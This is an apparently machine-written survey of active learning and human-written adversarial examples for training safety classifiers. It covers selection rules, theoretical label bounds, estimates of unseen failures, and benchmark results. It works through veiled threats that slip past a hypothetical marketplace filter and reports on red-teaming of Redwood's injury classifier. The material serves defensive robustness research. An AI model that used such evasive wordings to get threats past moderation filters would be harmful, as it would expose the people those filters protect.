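# Active learning and human-assisted data collection for adversarial training sets

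## What adversarial training sets are and where human effort goes

Adversarial training is a method for improving a machine learning model's worst behaviour. People or programs search for inputs on which the model fails, label each with the correct answer, add them to the training data and train the model again. These inputs are called *adversarial examples*, and a collection of them is an adversarial training set. The method is important for safety classifiers, the models that flag or block harmful material going into or out of another system. A filter that catches nearly every ordinary harmful message still fails if an attacker can keep rewording one until it gets through.

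For many of these systems, no program can check whether the model handled an input correctly, so a person has to read it. Each example therefore takes time, and a developer with a fixed budget has to decide which inputs people should label, which they should write themselves, and what to leave to machines. Active learning, a branch of machine learning, offers rules for choosing the inputs that people label.

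### One example through the loop

A hypothetical filter for a second-hand marketplace reads each message between buyers and sellers and assigns probabilities to three labels: threat, insult and ordinary message. It blocks the message if "threat" has the highest probability.

A *writer* is a person who composes or edits inputs to make the model fail. In this attack, the writer starts with "Refund me or I'll smash your windows", which the filter scores 0.98 for threat. She drops the violent verb and tries several wordings while watching the score, which researchers call having a model in the loop. She arrives at "Refund me. Big windows like yours are so expensive to replace." The filter scores this message 0.06 for threat, 0.02 for insult and 0.92 for ordinary, and lets it through.

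A *labeller*, who judges the correct answer and has not seen the score, then reads the message and marks it as a threat. If the labeller had marked it as ordinary, the filter would have been right and the writer's time would have been wasted. The developer adds the message to the training data under its correct label and retrains the filter. The new version blocks both the message and a variant about car paint. After a longer search, the writer finds "Refund me. Does your dog still sleep in the garden?", which passes the filter, and the process repeats.

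An early form of this loop needed no people because of the kind of adversarial example it used. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) describes alternating between training a network and searching for new adversarial examples. The researchers used these examples to keep updating a pool held alongside the original data.

### When a person has to judge the label

In the older and still common sense, an adversarial example is a dataset example plus a small, deliberately worst-case perturbation that leads the model to a confident wrong answer (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*). For example, a model may answer "bird" when every pixel of a bicycle photograph is shifted by an amount too small to notice. The new picture still shows a bicycle, so it keeps the original's label and nobody needs to look at it. A computer can therefore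 make as many such examples as the developer is willing to pay to compute.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats this kind of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an ordinary input, y for its label, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner step searches an allowed set 𝒮 for the perturbation δ that increases the loss most. The outer step adjusts the model to keep that loss low. The label y stays the same while x changes, which is valid only if 𝒮 is small. The same paper gives an example in which 𝒮 is too large. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, so the label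 "bicycle" would no longer be correct.

Real attackers have little reason to stay inside 𝒮. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports a search that found no compelling example of a real product or service in which an attack would have to be indistinguishable from an ordinary input. A subtle attack may be easier to deny or take longer to detect, but an attacker who cannot manage one can make a bigger change or start from a different input.

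*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which defenders would submit models that sort images into birds and bicycles, with the option to abstain. Attackers could submit any image, and would win if every human judge agreed that it plainly showed one of the two while the model confidently gave the other. An attack image need not be a altered copy of a labelled original, so the organisers could not reuse an existing label and needed people to judge the image. Attack images took almost no effort to make, but the organisers planned to limit each team to ten a day, citing the need for human evaluation.

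The word "unrestricted" has since gained a narrower meaning. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) uses it for large, visible changes to an image that don't alter what people recognise in it. These changes still start from an image with a known label, although someone may need to check that the label still applies.

The broad sense suits text better, because one added "not" can reverse a label and a complete rewording can preserve it. For example, the remark about expensive windows shares hardly any words with the open threat it came from. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) observe in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* that most earlier work on language models either had an automatic source of correct answers or kept to small changes that researchers assumed would not alter the answer. Their task, spotting injuries in fiction, had no automatic source,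 so they relied mainly on human attackers.

### Three jobs, one budget

People can do three kinds of work. They can label inputs that a rule selects from a *pool*, a large stock of unlabelled material such as last year's marketplace messages. They can write new inputs, as in the example above. They can also check machine-generated inputs, such as paraphrases of a threat that already worked.

Labelling is sometimes quick and easy, but Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes cases where it isn't: marking up recorded speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording, marking individual speech sounds can take 400 times as long, and labelling mentions of genes and diseases usually takes a biologist with a doctorate. The effort also varies within a single pool. Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, point out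 that inputs that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too, but most experiments assume that every label takes the same effort. A rule that selects difficult inputs may therefore reduce the number of labels needed without saving much time.

Writing adversarial examples also uses labelling time. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a web platform of the same name for collecting such data. Writers try to find inputs that a model gets wrong but another person would get right, and other people then verify the results. The examples from an hour of writing are therefore unusable until someone has spent further minutes checking them, and failed attempts take time too.

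When a machine generates the inputs, nearly all the human effort goes into checking them. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, had a language model paraphrase successful attacks, threw out the paraphrases that their classifier already caught, and gave the rest to labellers. A program can filter out inputs that the model already handles, but it cannot tell whether a remaining paraphrase is still harmful, at least when people are the only source of correct answers.

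### Choosing what to label

In active learning, a rule based on the current model selects which unlabelled inputs people label next. Margatina and Aletras describe the standard cycle, in which a developer trains a model on a small labelled set, scores the unlabelled pool with an *acquisition function*, sends the top-scoring batch to labellers, adds the answers to the labelled set and retrains. The cycle stops when the model does well enough on a separate test set or the money runs out. Settles gives a small example of the gain researchers hope for. A model classifying newsgroup posts as about baseball or hockey reached 81% accuracy after 30 chosen posts were labelled, compared with 73% after 30 random ones.

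The most common acquisition functions use *uncertainty sampling*, which selects the inputs the model is least sure how to label. According to IEEE's undated topic page *Active learning*, researchers use it as the default baseline for new methods. Settles describes three versions. In the notation used here, P(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to label y for input x, and ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the labels it ranks first and second.

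*Least confidence* takes the input whose top label has the lowest probability, so it looks for the largest value of

$$1 - P(\hat{y}_1 \mid x)$$

*Margin* takes the input with the narrowest gap between the top two labels, the smallest value of

$$P(\hat{y}_1 \mid x) - P(\hat{y}_2 \mid x)$$

*Entropy* takes all the labels into account, and looks for the largest value of

$$-\sum_i P(y_i \mid x)\,\log P(y_i \mid x)$$

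which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads the probability evenly.

With two labels, the formulas always agree because each picks the input whose probability is closest to 0.5, so a developer building a plain safe-or-unsafe filter can use any of them. They can pick different inputs when there are three labels. The three invented messages below are from the marketplace pool, with probabilities from the original filter and scores calculated by hand using natural logarithms.

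| Message | Threat | Insult | Ordinary | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Glass costs a fortune now, doesn't it?" | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.01 |
| B: "Paintwork costs a fortune now, doesn't it?" | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| C: "People like you get what they deserve." | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.04 |

Least confidence selects message A for labelling. Margin selects B, because "threat" and "ordinary" are nearly equally likely, and entropy selects C, because all three labels remain plausible. Settles suggests using margin or least confidence to reduce wrong answers and entropy to improve probability estimates, but he also reports mixed results from experiments comparing them.

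Now suppose the labellers have time for two messages. Least confidence and margin both choose A and B, which are practically the same message, and the second label adds little. *Diversity sampling* tries to avoid this by choosing inputs that differ from one another and from those that already have labels. A well-known version comes from Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, who pose it as the *k-centre problem*. Let L be the inputs that already have labels, S the new batch of at most b inputs, and d a distance between inputs. The task is to find

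$$\min_{S:\,|S|\le b}\;\max_i\;\min_{j \in S \cup L} d(x_i, x_j)$$

The aim is to pick the batch that gives the smallest *covering radius*, which is the largest distance from any input in the pool to its nearest labelled or chosen neighbour. Finding the exact best batch is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently on every large pool. A greedy method works tolerably well. It repeatedly adds the input furthest from everything labelled or chosen so far, until the batch is full. The resulting radius is at most twice the best possible one.

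The shortcut is easy to work by hand if the messages lie on a line. The open threat about smashing windows, the only labelled message, is at 0, C is at 3, A is at 7 and B is at 8. The greedy rule selects B first because it is furthest from the labelled message. A is then 1 from B, while C is 3 from its nearest labelled neighbour, so C is selected next and the radius falls to 1. Choosing A and B would have left the radius at 3. The two messages with the highest entropy, C and A, also give a radius of 1 here, but only by chance, because the entropy formula doesn't use distances.

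This matters when inputs are chosen in batches. Settles' formulas score one input at a time, but Sener and Savarese note that a single extra label hardly changes a deep network and that retraining after each one would take far too long. They plotted 1,000 images chosen for uncertainty by a rule with access to the true labels, and these left a large part of the space uncovered. The images chosen by their own method were spread evenly across it.

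Both kinds of rule can waste labels on outliers. The input furthest from everything else may be junk, so Sener and Savarese allow their full method to leave a small number of outliers uncovered. An earlier edition of Settles's survey, *Active Learning Literature Survey* (2009), illustrates the problem for uncertainty with an input that sits exactly on the model's dividing line but resembles nothing else in the data, so its label teaches the model very little. Researchers have also combined the two kinds of rule, but according to Margatina and Aletras, no acquisition function consistently performs best, and many often fail to beat random selection.

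Uncertainty sampling can miss the failures that an attacker exploits, because it looks for inputs near the model's dividing line and those failures may be nowhere near it. The message about expensive windows that got past the filter scores 0.08 on least confidence, 0.86 on margin and 0.32 on entropy. It would rank below A, B and C on all three measures because the filter was confidently wrong. Brown and colleagues stress that models often assign high confidence to blatant errors. Kiela and colleagues suggest rewarding writers for inputs that leave a model very unsure even when its answer is right. That would widen the range of inputs writers bring in, but it would not help a selection rule find the confident mistakes already in a pool.

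### Choosing from a pool or making new inputs

A selection rule can only return inputs that are already in the pool. If nobody on the marketplace has yet made a threat by asking about a dog, the rule can't find an example of one. The alternative is *query synthesis*, in which a program constructs a new input and people label it.

Settles describes a 1992 experiment by Lang and Baum in which a learning program drew handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the drawings were hybrids that matched no real character. The program was looking for images halfway between two characters, and such an image may well be neither.

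Zhu and Bento (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*, tried again with a better image generator. They trained it on all the unlabelled images, searched for inputs that made it produce images close to the classifier's dividing line, had people label those images, and retrained the classifier. The method worked on some tasks. A classifier trained on 350 labelled images of the digits 5 and 7 did better on digits from a different collection than one trained on all 11,000 images in the pool. On cats and dogs, labellers could not confidently identify most of the generated pictures, so Zhu and Bento switched to cars and horses. When the test digits came from the same collection as the training digits, accuracy began to fall after about 100 examples. They suspect that the generator was producing near-copies of the same borderline image, which would be the A-and-B problem again, with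 no pool to limit it.

Zhu and Bento compare their method to adversarial training, with an active learning criterion in place of the small perturbation. Human writers also do a kind of query synthesis. They are slow, but they know what a threat is, and what they write is nearly always readable.

### Volume and coverage

The repeated digits and the two messages about repair bills raise the question of what a training set needs more of. Its *volume* is the number of adversarial examples in it. Its *coverage* is the share of the distinct ways the model can fail that the set represents:

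$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{kinds of failure with at least one example in the set}}{\text{all kinds of failure the model has}}$$

Suppose the marketplace filter has four blind spots: remarks about the cost of repairs, questions about pets, threats in slang, and threats spread over several messages. A hundred variations on the glass and paint remarks address only the first, so the volume is 100 and the coverage is one quarter. Adding the dog message raises the volume to 101 and the coverage to one half. Real image classifiers have the same gap between volume and coverage. Brown and colleagues point out that training against small changes to every pixel gives no protection against small rotations, and more examples of pixel changes would not have fixed that.

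Coverage is harder to measure than volume because nobody has a full list of a model's failures, and whether glass and paint are one kind of failure or two depends on who groups them. The covering radius may be a poor substitute because Sener and Savarese compute its distances from activations in the last layer of the network they are training. A filter that misclassifies a veiled threat as small talk may well place it close to real small talk, and the k-centre rule would then treat that region as already covered.

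Ziegler and colleagues describe the hope that adversarial training will push a model away from catastrophic failures if the attacks sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs. Their project doubled the time that contractors needed to find a new failure but did not eliminate failures. In a 2022 post on what to try next, Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that ran the project, suggested that stronger attacks could produce more adversarial data and cover a wider range of vulnerabilities. It listed better tools for human attackers, strong active learning and mostly automated attacks as possible ways to make attacks stronger.

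## What theory says about how many examples are needed and which

### The price of a rare failure

If a filter fails on a share p of its ordinary inputs and people label inputs drawn at random, they will need about 1/p labels on average to find each failure. The chance that n labels turn up no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a developer who stops after 1/p labels has about a 37% chance of finding none. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/p labels.

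Redwood Research trained a classifier to filter injuries out of machine-written fiction. Before adversarial training, about 0.003% of the passages it let through contained an injury. Redwood estimated that finding one such passage by random labelling would take about 30,000 labels and cost about $10,000. Contractors who tried to fool the same classifier, using software tools, found a failure every 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8 each.

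These prices imply a break-even point. One random label costs $10,000/30,000, or about 33 cents, so a failure found by labelling costs 0.33/p dollars. That equals the $8 for a written one when

$$p = \frac{0.33}{8} \approx 0.04$$

When a filter fails on less than about 4% of ordinary traffic, writing adversarial examples is cheaper per failure found than searching that traffic. At a failure rate of 0.003%, it is more than a thousand times cheaper. After adversarial training, the contractors needed 26 minutes per failure, which doubles the cost of writing and halves the break-even rate to about 2%. Most filters worth attacking fail less often than that, so writing is still cheaper for them.

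The 4% is a rough figure, because a filter that failed so often would probably also be easier to fool, and writers would then charge less than $8 per failure. Most of the thousandfold gap comes from looking for failures on purpose rather than from the software, which roughly doubled the contractors' speed in Redwood's follow-up test.

Random labelling and human writers find different kinds of failures. Random labelling finds failures in proportion to how often they occur, so it also measures the failure rate, and training on the results targets the mistakes that ordinary users run into. But it can't find a trick that nobody has used yet. Writers find the failures they can think of. Ziegler said in the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the contractors had used a handful of strategies and probably left parts of the space unexplored. The failure rate on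 ordinary passages fell from 0.003% to 0.002% after training on their examples, a change well within the error bars.

### Searching a line

For some problems, active learning greatly reduces the number of labels needed. The textbook case is finding a threshold on a line. Suppose labellers consider unanswered messages to be harassment once the sender has sent more than a certain number in a day, but nobody has written down the cut-off. A developer sorts 1,000 conversations by the number of these messages. The labels, which the developer doesn't yet know, are then all "fine" up to some point and all "harassment" after it, and the task is to find that point.

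Let ε be the share of conversations the developer is willing to get wrong. With random labelling, the number of labels needed grows like 1/ε, because a labelled conversation has to fall within ε of the cut-off by chance. Active learning labels the middle conversation, which settles the labels of one half, then repeats the step on the other half, so it needs about log₂(1/ε) labels. For an ε of one in a thousand, that is about 10 labels, where random labelling needs on the order of 1,000. A smaller demonstration in MIT's lecture notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* reaches the boundary with about 6 chosen labels, compared with close to 100 random ones.

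The saving applies only to labels. The learner still has to search through around 1/ε unlabelled conversations, although these cost almost nothing to collect on a busy marketplace.

### The hidden pocket

Dasgupta showed in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) that a small change to the problem removes the saving. Suppose the harmful inputs fill a short interval somewhere on the line, with harmless inputs on both sides. Divide the line into 1/p stretches that each hold a share p of the inputs. The harmful interval could be any one of these stretches, or it might not exist. Labelling an input as harmless rules out only its own stretch, so people must label something in about half the stretches to have even odds of finding the harmful interval. No selection rule can do better, however large the pool is, so the number of labels needed is of order 1/p, just as it is for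 random labelling.

Everything changes once a label lands inside the pocket. The learner now has a harmful point with harmless points on either side, and it can find each edge by repeated halving. Dasgupta's scheme therefore has a total cost of about

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{p}}_{\text{finding the pocket}} + \underbrace{2\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}_{\text{tracing its edges}}$$

up to constant factors. To put numbers on this, imagine a million messages along a line with 100 harmful ones side by side. Finding one of them takes about 10,000 random labels. Tracing both edges exactly takes at most about 40 more. At Redwood's prices, the search costs about $3,300 and the tracing about $13. If a writer supplies one message from inside the pocket for $8, the whole job costs about $21.

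Dasgupta also gave a general measure of how much a well-chosen label can achieve, called the *splitting index* ρ. Among the classifiers that fit all the labels collected so far, some pairs disagree on more than a share ε of the inputs. The index is the share of these pairs in which a good query is guaranteed to eliminate at least one classifier, whichever label comes back. Any active learner needs at least about 1/ρ labels. For the threshold, ρ is one half, but for the hidden pocket it is only about ε, because each query eliminates a single candidate location.

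One of his examples shows a way around this problem. He adds a small share of unusual inputs to the pool, chosen so that a classifier with a tiny pocket among the ordinary inputs divides the unusual ones evenly. Repeated halving on the unusual inputs then finds the pocket. However, the pool has to be big enough to contain some of them. If they make up a share τ of all inputs, the learner has to collect about 1/τ unlabelled inputs before it sees one.

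Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman replied in 2008 that lower bounds like these should be read carefully, because in the limit active learning does help, often exponentially, in many cases where researchers had believed it didn't. The pocket example shows how both positions can be right. Finding the pocket takes 1/p labels, and that number stays fixed as the developer demands more precise edges, while the number of labels needed under random labelling keeps growing. But a safety developer who doesn't know that the pocket exists has little use for precise edges, and finding the pocket is most of the problem.

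*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) lists two conditions under which active learning provably reduces the number of labels needed: label noise that stays low in a particular technical sense, and a classifier that is allowed to abstain for a fixed penalty. A filter could abstain by sending a doubtful message to a moderator. This is sensible near a known boundary, but the filter would not abstain on a veiled threat that it confidently classifies as harmless.

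### Writers find pockets and algorithms trace them

Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, built this division of work into an algorithm. Their learner can ask a person either to judge a given input (a *label* request) or to find an input that every classifier still under consideration gets wrong (a *search* request). They illustrate this with a hate speech filter, for which a simple web search quickly finds examples, while a random batch of text may well contain none.

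The algorithm starts with the simplest possible rule, which treats everything as harmless. If a searcher finds a counterexample, that rule must be too simple, so the learner moves to a richer family of classifiers, such as those with one pocket. It then uses label requests to trace the pocket's edges. Another search either finds a second pocket, which calls for a richer family still, or comes back empty, in which case the learner tightens its error target. With k pockets on a line, the algorithm makes at most

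$$k + \log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

search requests, and the number of label requests grows only with powers of k and of log(1/ε). For the marketplace filter's four blind spots and an ε of one in a thousand, that is at most 14 searches, if one pretends that the blind spots are intervals on a line.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that a search can replace any label request and narrow down the remaining classifiers at least as much. They keep label requests because labels are usually cheaper. They also warn that some counterexamples teach the learner very little. A mistake right beside a decision boundary that the learner has already partly located provides almost no information about other inputs. Writers therefore use their time best by looking for mistakes far from the failures already in the training set.

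This algorithm requests labels for inputs on which the remaining classifiers disagree. Redwood tried something similar, and Ziegler told Filan that labelling passages on which several trained classifiers disagreed gave more improvement per label, but not enough to be worth including in the paper. Selecting inputs by disagreement has the same weakness as selecting them by uncertainty. If all the classifiers were trained on data with no examples from a pocket, they will probably all classify its inputs as harmless, and the rule will never send those inputs to a labeller.

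The guarantee assumes that if a search finds no counterexample, none exists. No human writer can meet this assumption, because giving up after an hour shows only that the next failure is hard to find. The division of work still makes sense without the assumption, but the guarantee about when to stop no longer holds.

### Why one seed may not be enough

When inputs lie on a line, one harmful example is enough to get started. Text and images have many more dimensions, where one example can be nearly useless to a learner that can only pick from a pool. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, studied inputs with d features drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, with a flat boundary separating the harmful inputs, a share p of the total, from the rest.

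In high dimensions, nearly all the inputs in a pool lie at right angles to one another. Knowing that one input is harmful therefore reveals almost nothing about which others are, and finding each new one takes another 1/p labels until the learner has about d harmful examples, whose average points towards the harmful side. This requires around d/p labels in total, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is hardly better than random labelling. A selection rule can do better only if the pool grows exponentially with d.

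A learner that can compose its own inputs needs fewer labels. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that needs about 1/p + d queries, again ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 features and a p of one in 10,000, the pool-based learner needs about a million labels, while the learner that composes its own inputs needs a little over 10,000. If someone also supplies a few random examples from the harmful side, the 1/p term disappears, and the number of queries falls to around 100 times a logarithmic factor.

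For a developer, this suggests asking writers for several different seeds, then having people or programs compose variations around each one for labellers to judge. Looking for similar messages in last year's traffic is much less promising. The theorem assumes that every composed input has a meaningful answer, which was not true of Lang and Baum's hybrid characters. It also assumes that the seeds are random draws from the harmful side. Writers who favour the same trick will produce similar seeds, and the average of those seeds may point in the wrong direction.

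The model has only one flat boundary, while a real filter's failures are likely to be scattered over many regions with irregular edges. The exact counts are therefore a poor guide to how many examples a real filter needs. The result arises because one example is weak evidence about a high-dimensional region, and that seems likely to be true of real filters too.

### How much data robust learning needs

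The results so far concern finding failures. Related theory covers how many ordinary examples a model needs to withstand an attacker who can change its inputs only in ways drawn from a known set. This is the small-perturbation setting discussed earlier.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found that robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning in a very simple model. The model has two classes, each a spherical Gaussian in d dimensions. Their centres are mirror images of each other, about √d from the origin. The noise in each feature has a standard deviation of about d^{1/4}, so any single feature only weakly predicts the class. Ordinary learning still needs only one labelled example to classify new inputs with at most 1% error.

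Now let an attacker shift every feature by up to r. The number of examples needed becomes about

$$n \approx r^2\sqrt{d}$$

and any method that uses fewer by more than a logarithmic factor does hardly better than guessing. With a million features and an r of one quarter, this is about 62 times as many examples, up to a constant.

Rough arithmetic shows where the formula comes from. A classifier built from one example has weights that are mostly noise. When it adds up d features, the noise largely cancels and the true signal adds up to about d. The attacker avoids this cancellation by pushing each feature in the direction that does the most harm given its weight. These pushes add up to about r × d × d^{1/4}, which is far more than the signal when d is large. Averaging n examples shrinks both the noise in the weights and the attacker's total push by a factor of √n, so the push drops below the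 signal once n exceeds r²√d.

The gap depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature back to +1 or −1 needs no more than ordinary learning, because rounding erases the attacker's small shifts. They suggest this is why robustness was easy to achieve on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, their network fitted the training images even under attack, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly.

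Much of the extra data may not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, returned to the Gaussian model and used *self-training*. They train a first classifier on the few labelled examples, let it label a large unlabelled set, and train the final classifier on those guesses. If n₀ labelled examples are enough for modest ordinary accuracy, the method reaches high robust accuracy with the same n₀ labels and a number of unlabelled examples proportional to

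$$n_0\, r^2 \sqrt{d/n_0}$$

That is the number of labelled examples robust learning would otherwise need, up to a constant. The first classifier makes many mistakes, but it is right more often than wrong, so its errors average out over a large enough set.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a matching result from the same period. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) removed the Gaussian assumption in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*. They proved that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning can need arbitrarily fewer labels than earlier methods, whatever distribution the inputs come from. Unlabelled data also helped in experiments by Carmon and colleagues, where adding 531,000 unlabelled photographs of house numbers to a training set raised accuracy under attack by 4 to 10 points. Using the true labels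 would have added at most one more point.

Self-training needs unlabelled data that is relevant to the task. Carmon and colleagues show that if only a fraction α of the data is relevant, the number of relevant examples needed grows by a factor of 1/α. When one example in ten is relevant, the developer needs ten times as many relevant examples, and so a hundred times as much data overall.

A more serious problem for a safety filter is that self-training needs the first classifier to be right more often than wrong on the inputs that matter. The marketplace filter was confidently wrong about the remark on expensive windows. Self-training would label that remark and every similar message in the pool as ordinary, then train the next version to make the same mistake with more confidence. Unlabelled data can make a model's correct answers more stable, but it is much less useful for finding inputs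 the model got wrong from the start.

### The worst case has become less bad

Theorists measure the flexibility of a family of classifiers by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension. For robust learning, until recently, the best known general upper bound on that number grew exponentially with the VC dimension.

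In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) reduced the bound to a linear one with a simple method. It draws many random resamples of the training set, trains a classifier on each one to resist every permitted change, and takes a majority vote. For almost every input, there may be a permitted change that fools any one of these classifiers, but that change tends to fool few of the others. The vote is essential because, for some very simple families of classifiers, no method that outputs a single member of the family can learn robustly at all.

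This is consistent with the gap that Schmidt and colleagues found. A linear classifier on d features has a VC dimension of about d, so Montasser's bound allows on the order of d examples, well above r²√d. Ordinary learning is unusually easy in the Gaussian model, where it needs just one example, and robust learning loses some of that advantage.

Montasser's theorem covers any set of permitted changes, so the set for a threat could in principle contain every rewording that is still a threat. However, the training step has to find a classifier that handles all the permitted changes to every training example. For rewordings, somebody must be able to find the ones the classifier gets wrong and confirm that they are still threats. The theorem's example count includes only the original labelled examples and leaves out this searching and checking, which is most of the effort for a filter.

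Relaxing the goal can also reduce the number of examples needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which resisting all but a small share of the permitted changes takes no more data than ordinary learning, while resisting every change takes far more. The relaxed goal suits random noise but not an attacker, who will search for the remaining changes.

No theory appears to combine these strands. Diakonikolas and colleagues count the queries needed for ordinary accuracy, and Montasser counts the random examples needed for robust accuracy. Neither result gives the number of chosen labels and written examples a developer would need to make a classifier robust.

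### Estimating what is still missing

A developer who has collected a set of failures also wants to know how many kinds are absent. Ecologists face the same question when they have trapped insects for a month and want to know how much of the local population belongs to species they haven't caught. A common answer is the *Good-Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised while breaking the German navy's Enigma ciphers, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. If n is the number of failures found and Φ₁ is the number of kinds that turned up exactly once, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

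$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

Suppose writers have found 50 failures of the marketplace filter: 21 remarks about repair costs, 12 questions about pets, 8 threats in slang, 4 threats spread over several messages, and 5 one-offs, including an offer to send funeral flowers. The one-offs are 5/50 of the total, so about one in ten of the next failures should be of a new kind.

One-offs matter because, if each failure is removed from the collection in turn, only the five one-offs would have been new to the other 49. As *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) explains, the estimate is therefore exactly right on average for a collection of 49 failures. Its bias for the full collection of 50 is tiny.

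Chance variation is a bigger worry. Lee and Böhme put the typical error for n failures on the order of 1/√n, which is about 0.14 for 50 failures, larger than the estimate itself, and about 0.014 for 5,000. They also used an automated search to find estimators for particular samples with mean squared errors about 80% as large as Good-Turing's. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound showing that the true missing share has at most an e^{−t²n} chance of exceeding its own average by more than t. For a t of 0.1, about 300 failures are enough to keep that chance below 5%.

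The estimate also differs from coverage as defined earlier. Coverage counts all kinds of failure equally, while Good-Turing estimates the share of future failures that will be of a kind not yet seen. If that share is a tenth, it could be made up of one fairly common kind or a thousand very rare ones, and an attacker needs to find only one failure. The estimate also depends on how the developer groups failures. It would have been zero if the one-offs had been filed together under "other", and close to one if every distinct wording had counted as its own kind.

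Software testers use similar estimates in fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) defines the *residual risk* as the probability that the next test input reveals a bug, and notes that this is at most the probability that the input reaches new code. If the probability of reaching new code is small, testers have a reason to stop. But the argument depends on every input being drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and adversarial data collection breaks that condition in several ways.

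Attackers learn from success, so a writer who gets a remark about windows past the filter will try paint, tyres and fences next. This adds repeats but no one-offs, which makes the estimate too low. If the developer pays a bonus for new tricks, the estimate can instead be too high. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the equivalent problem in software testing *adaptive bias*. Many fuzzers use what they have found so far to decide what to try next, so the probability of hitting a particular error rises during the search. The paper presents new estimators to deal with this, but they are designed for programs that search by known rules, and a contractor's hunches are harder to model.

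Retraining changes the population of failures. Suppose the developer trains the filter on the 50 failures and it learns to block every remark about repair costs. If nothing else changes, the old records now contain 29 relevant failures, 5 of them one-offs, and the estimate rises from 10% to 17% without any new discoveries. In practice, the new version will also have fixed some failures of the other kinds and may have introduced new ones, so the old counts don't describe the retrained filter.

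Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the people who searched for failures. If all the contractors rely on the same few strategies, one-offs become scarce and the estimate approaches zero, even though an outsider might break the filter quickly. A developer can get closer to the required conditions by freezing the model, recruiting writers who can't see one another's work, and counting only the first failure each one finds. With 300 writers, that would give a usable estimate for one version of the filter and attackers who resemble the writers.

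## Benchmark experiments on choosing examples for adversarial training

Researchers usually test selection rules by simulation. They hide the labels in a labeled dataset and reveal each one when the rule selects that example. This requires no new labeling, so they can repeat the search many times and compare every rule with random choice. Most of these experiments measure accuracy on ordinary inputs. A few also measure *robustness*, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack has altered them.

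### Eleven rules under attack

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *DRE*, trained 15,105 networks to compare 11 acquisition functions, including random choice. They used four datasets of small images: MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (greyscale clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). They used three network architectures for CIFAR-10 and one for each of the other datasets, giving six pairings of dataset and architecture.

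The first experiments used ordinary active learning, without adversarial training. In a count of the published results, the ten informed rules beat random choice on accuracy in 59 of 60 comparisons. However, no network classified more than 0.20% of attacked images correctly.

They then added adversarial training to the cycle and called the combination *adversarial-robust active learning* (ARAL). It starts with labels for 200 randomly chosen images on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 1,000 on the other two datasets. In each round, the acquisition function picks 200 or 500 more images and the simulation reveals their labels. A program then alters every labelled image, changing its pixels in small steps that raise the network's loss, and the network trains on the altered copies instead of the originals. The copies keep the original labels, so a developer using ARAL would pay people only to label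 ordinary images.

The table gives the percentage accuracy and then robustness after each rule had used its whole budget. The attack is Auto attack, a standard combination of several methods and the strongest of the three in the study. *Core-set* is the k-centre rule of Sener and Savarese, and *DFAL* picks the images that need the smallest change to flip the network's answer. *DRE* is the rule Guo and colleagues propose.

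| Images, network and labels used | Entropy | Core-set | DFAL | Random | DRE | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5, 5,000 | 98.5 / 51.9 | 98.6 / 53.8 | 98.4 / 52.5 | 98.3 / 63.9 | 98.6 / 67.7 | 98.7 / 76.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5, 6,000 | 64.4 / 18.7 | 73.0 / 22.8 | 72.4 / 18.1 | 72.6 / 31.9 | 73.8 / 33.8 | 72.6 / 34.1 |
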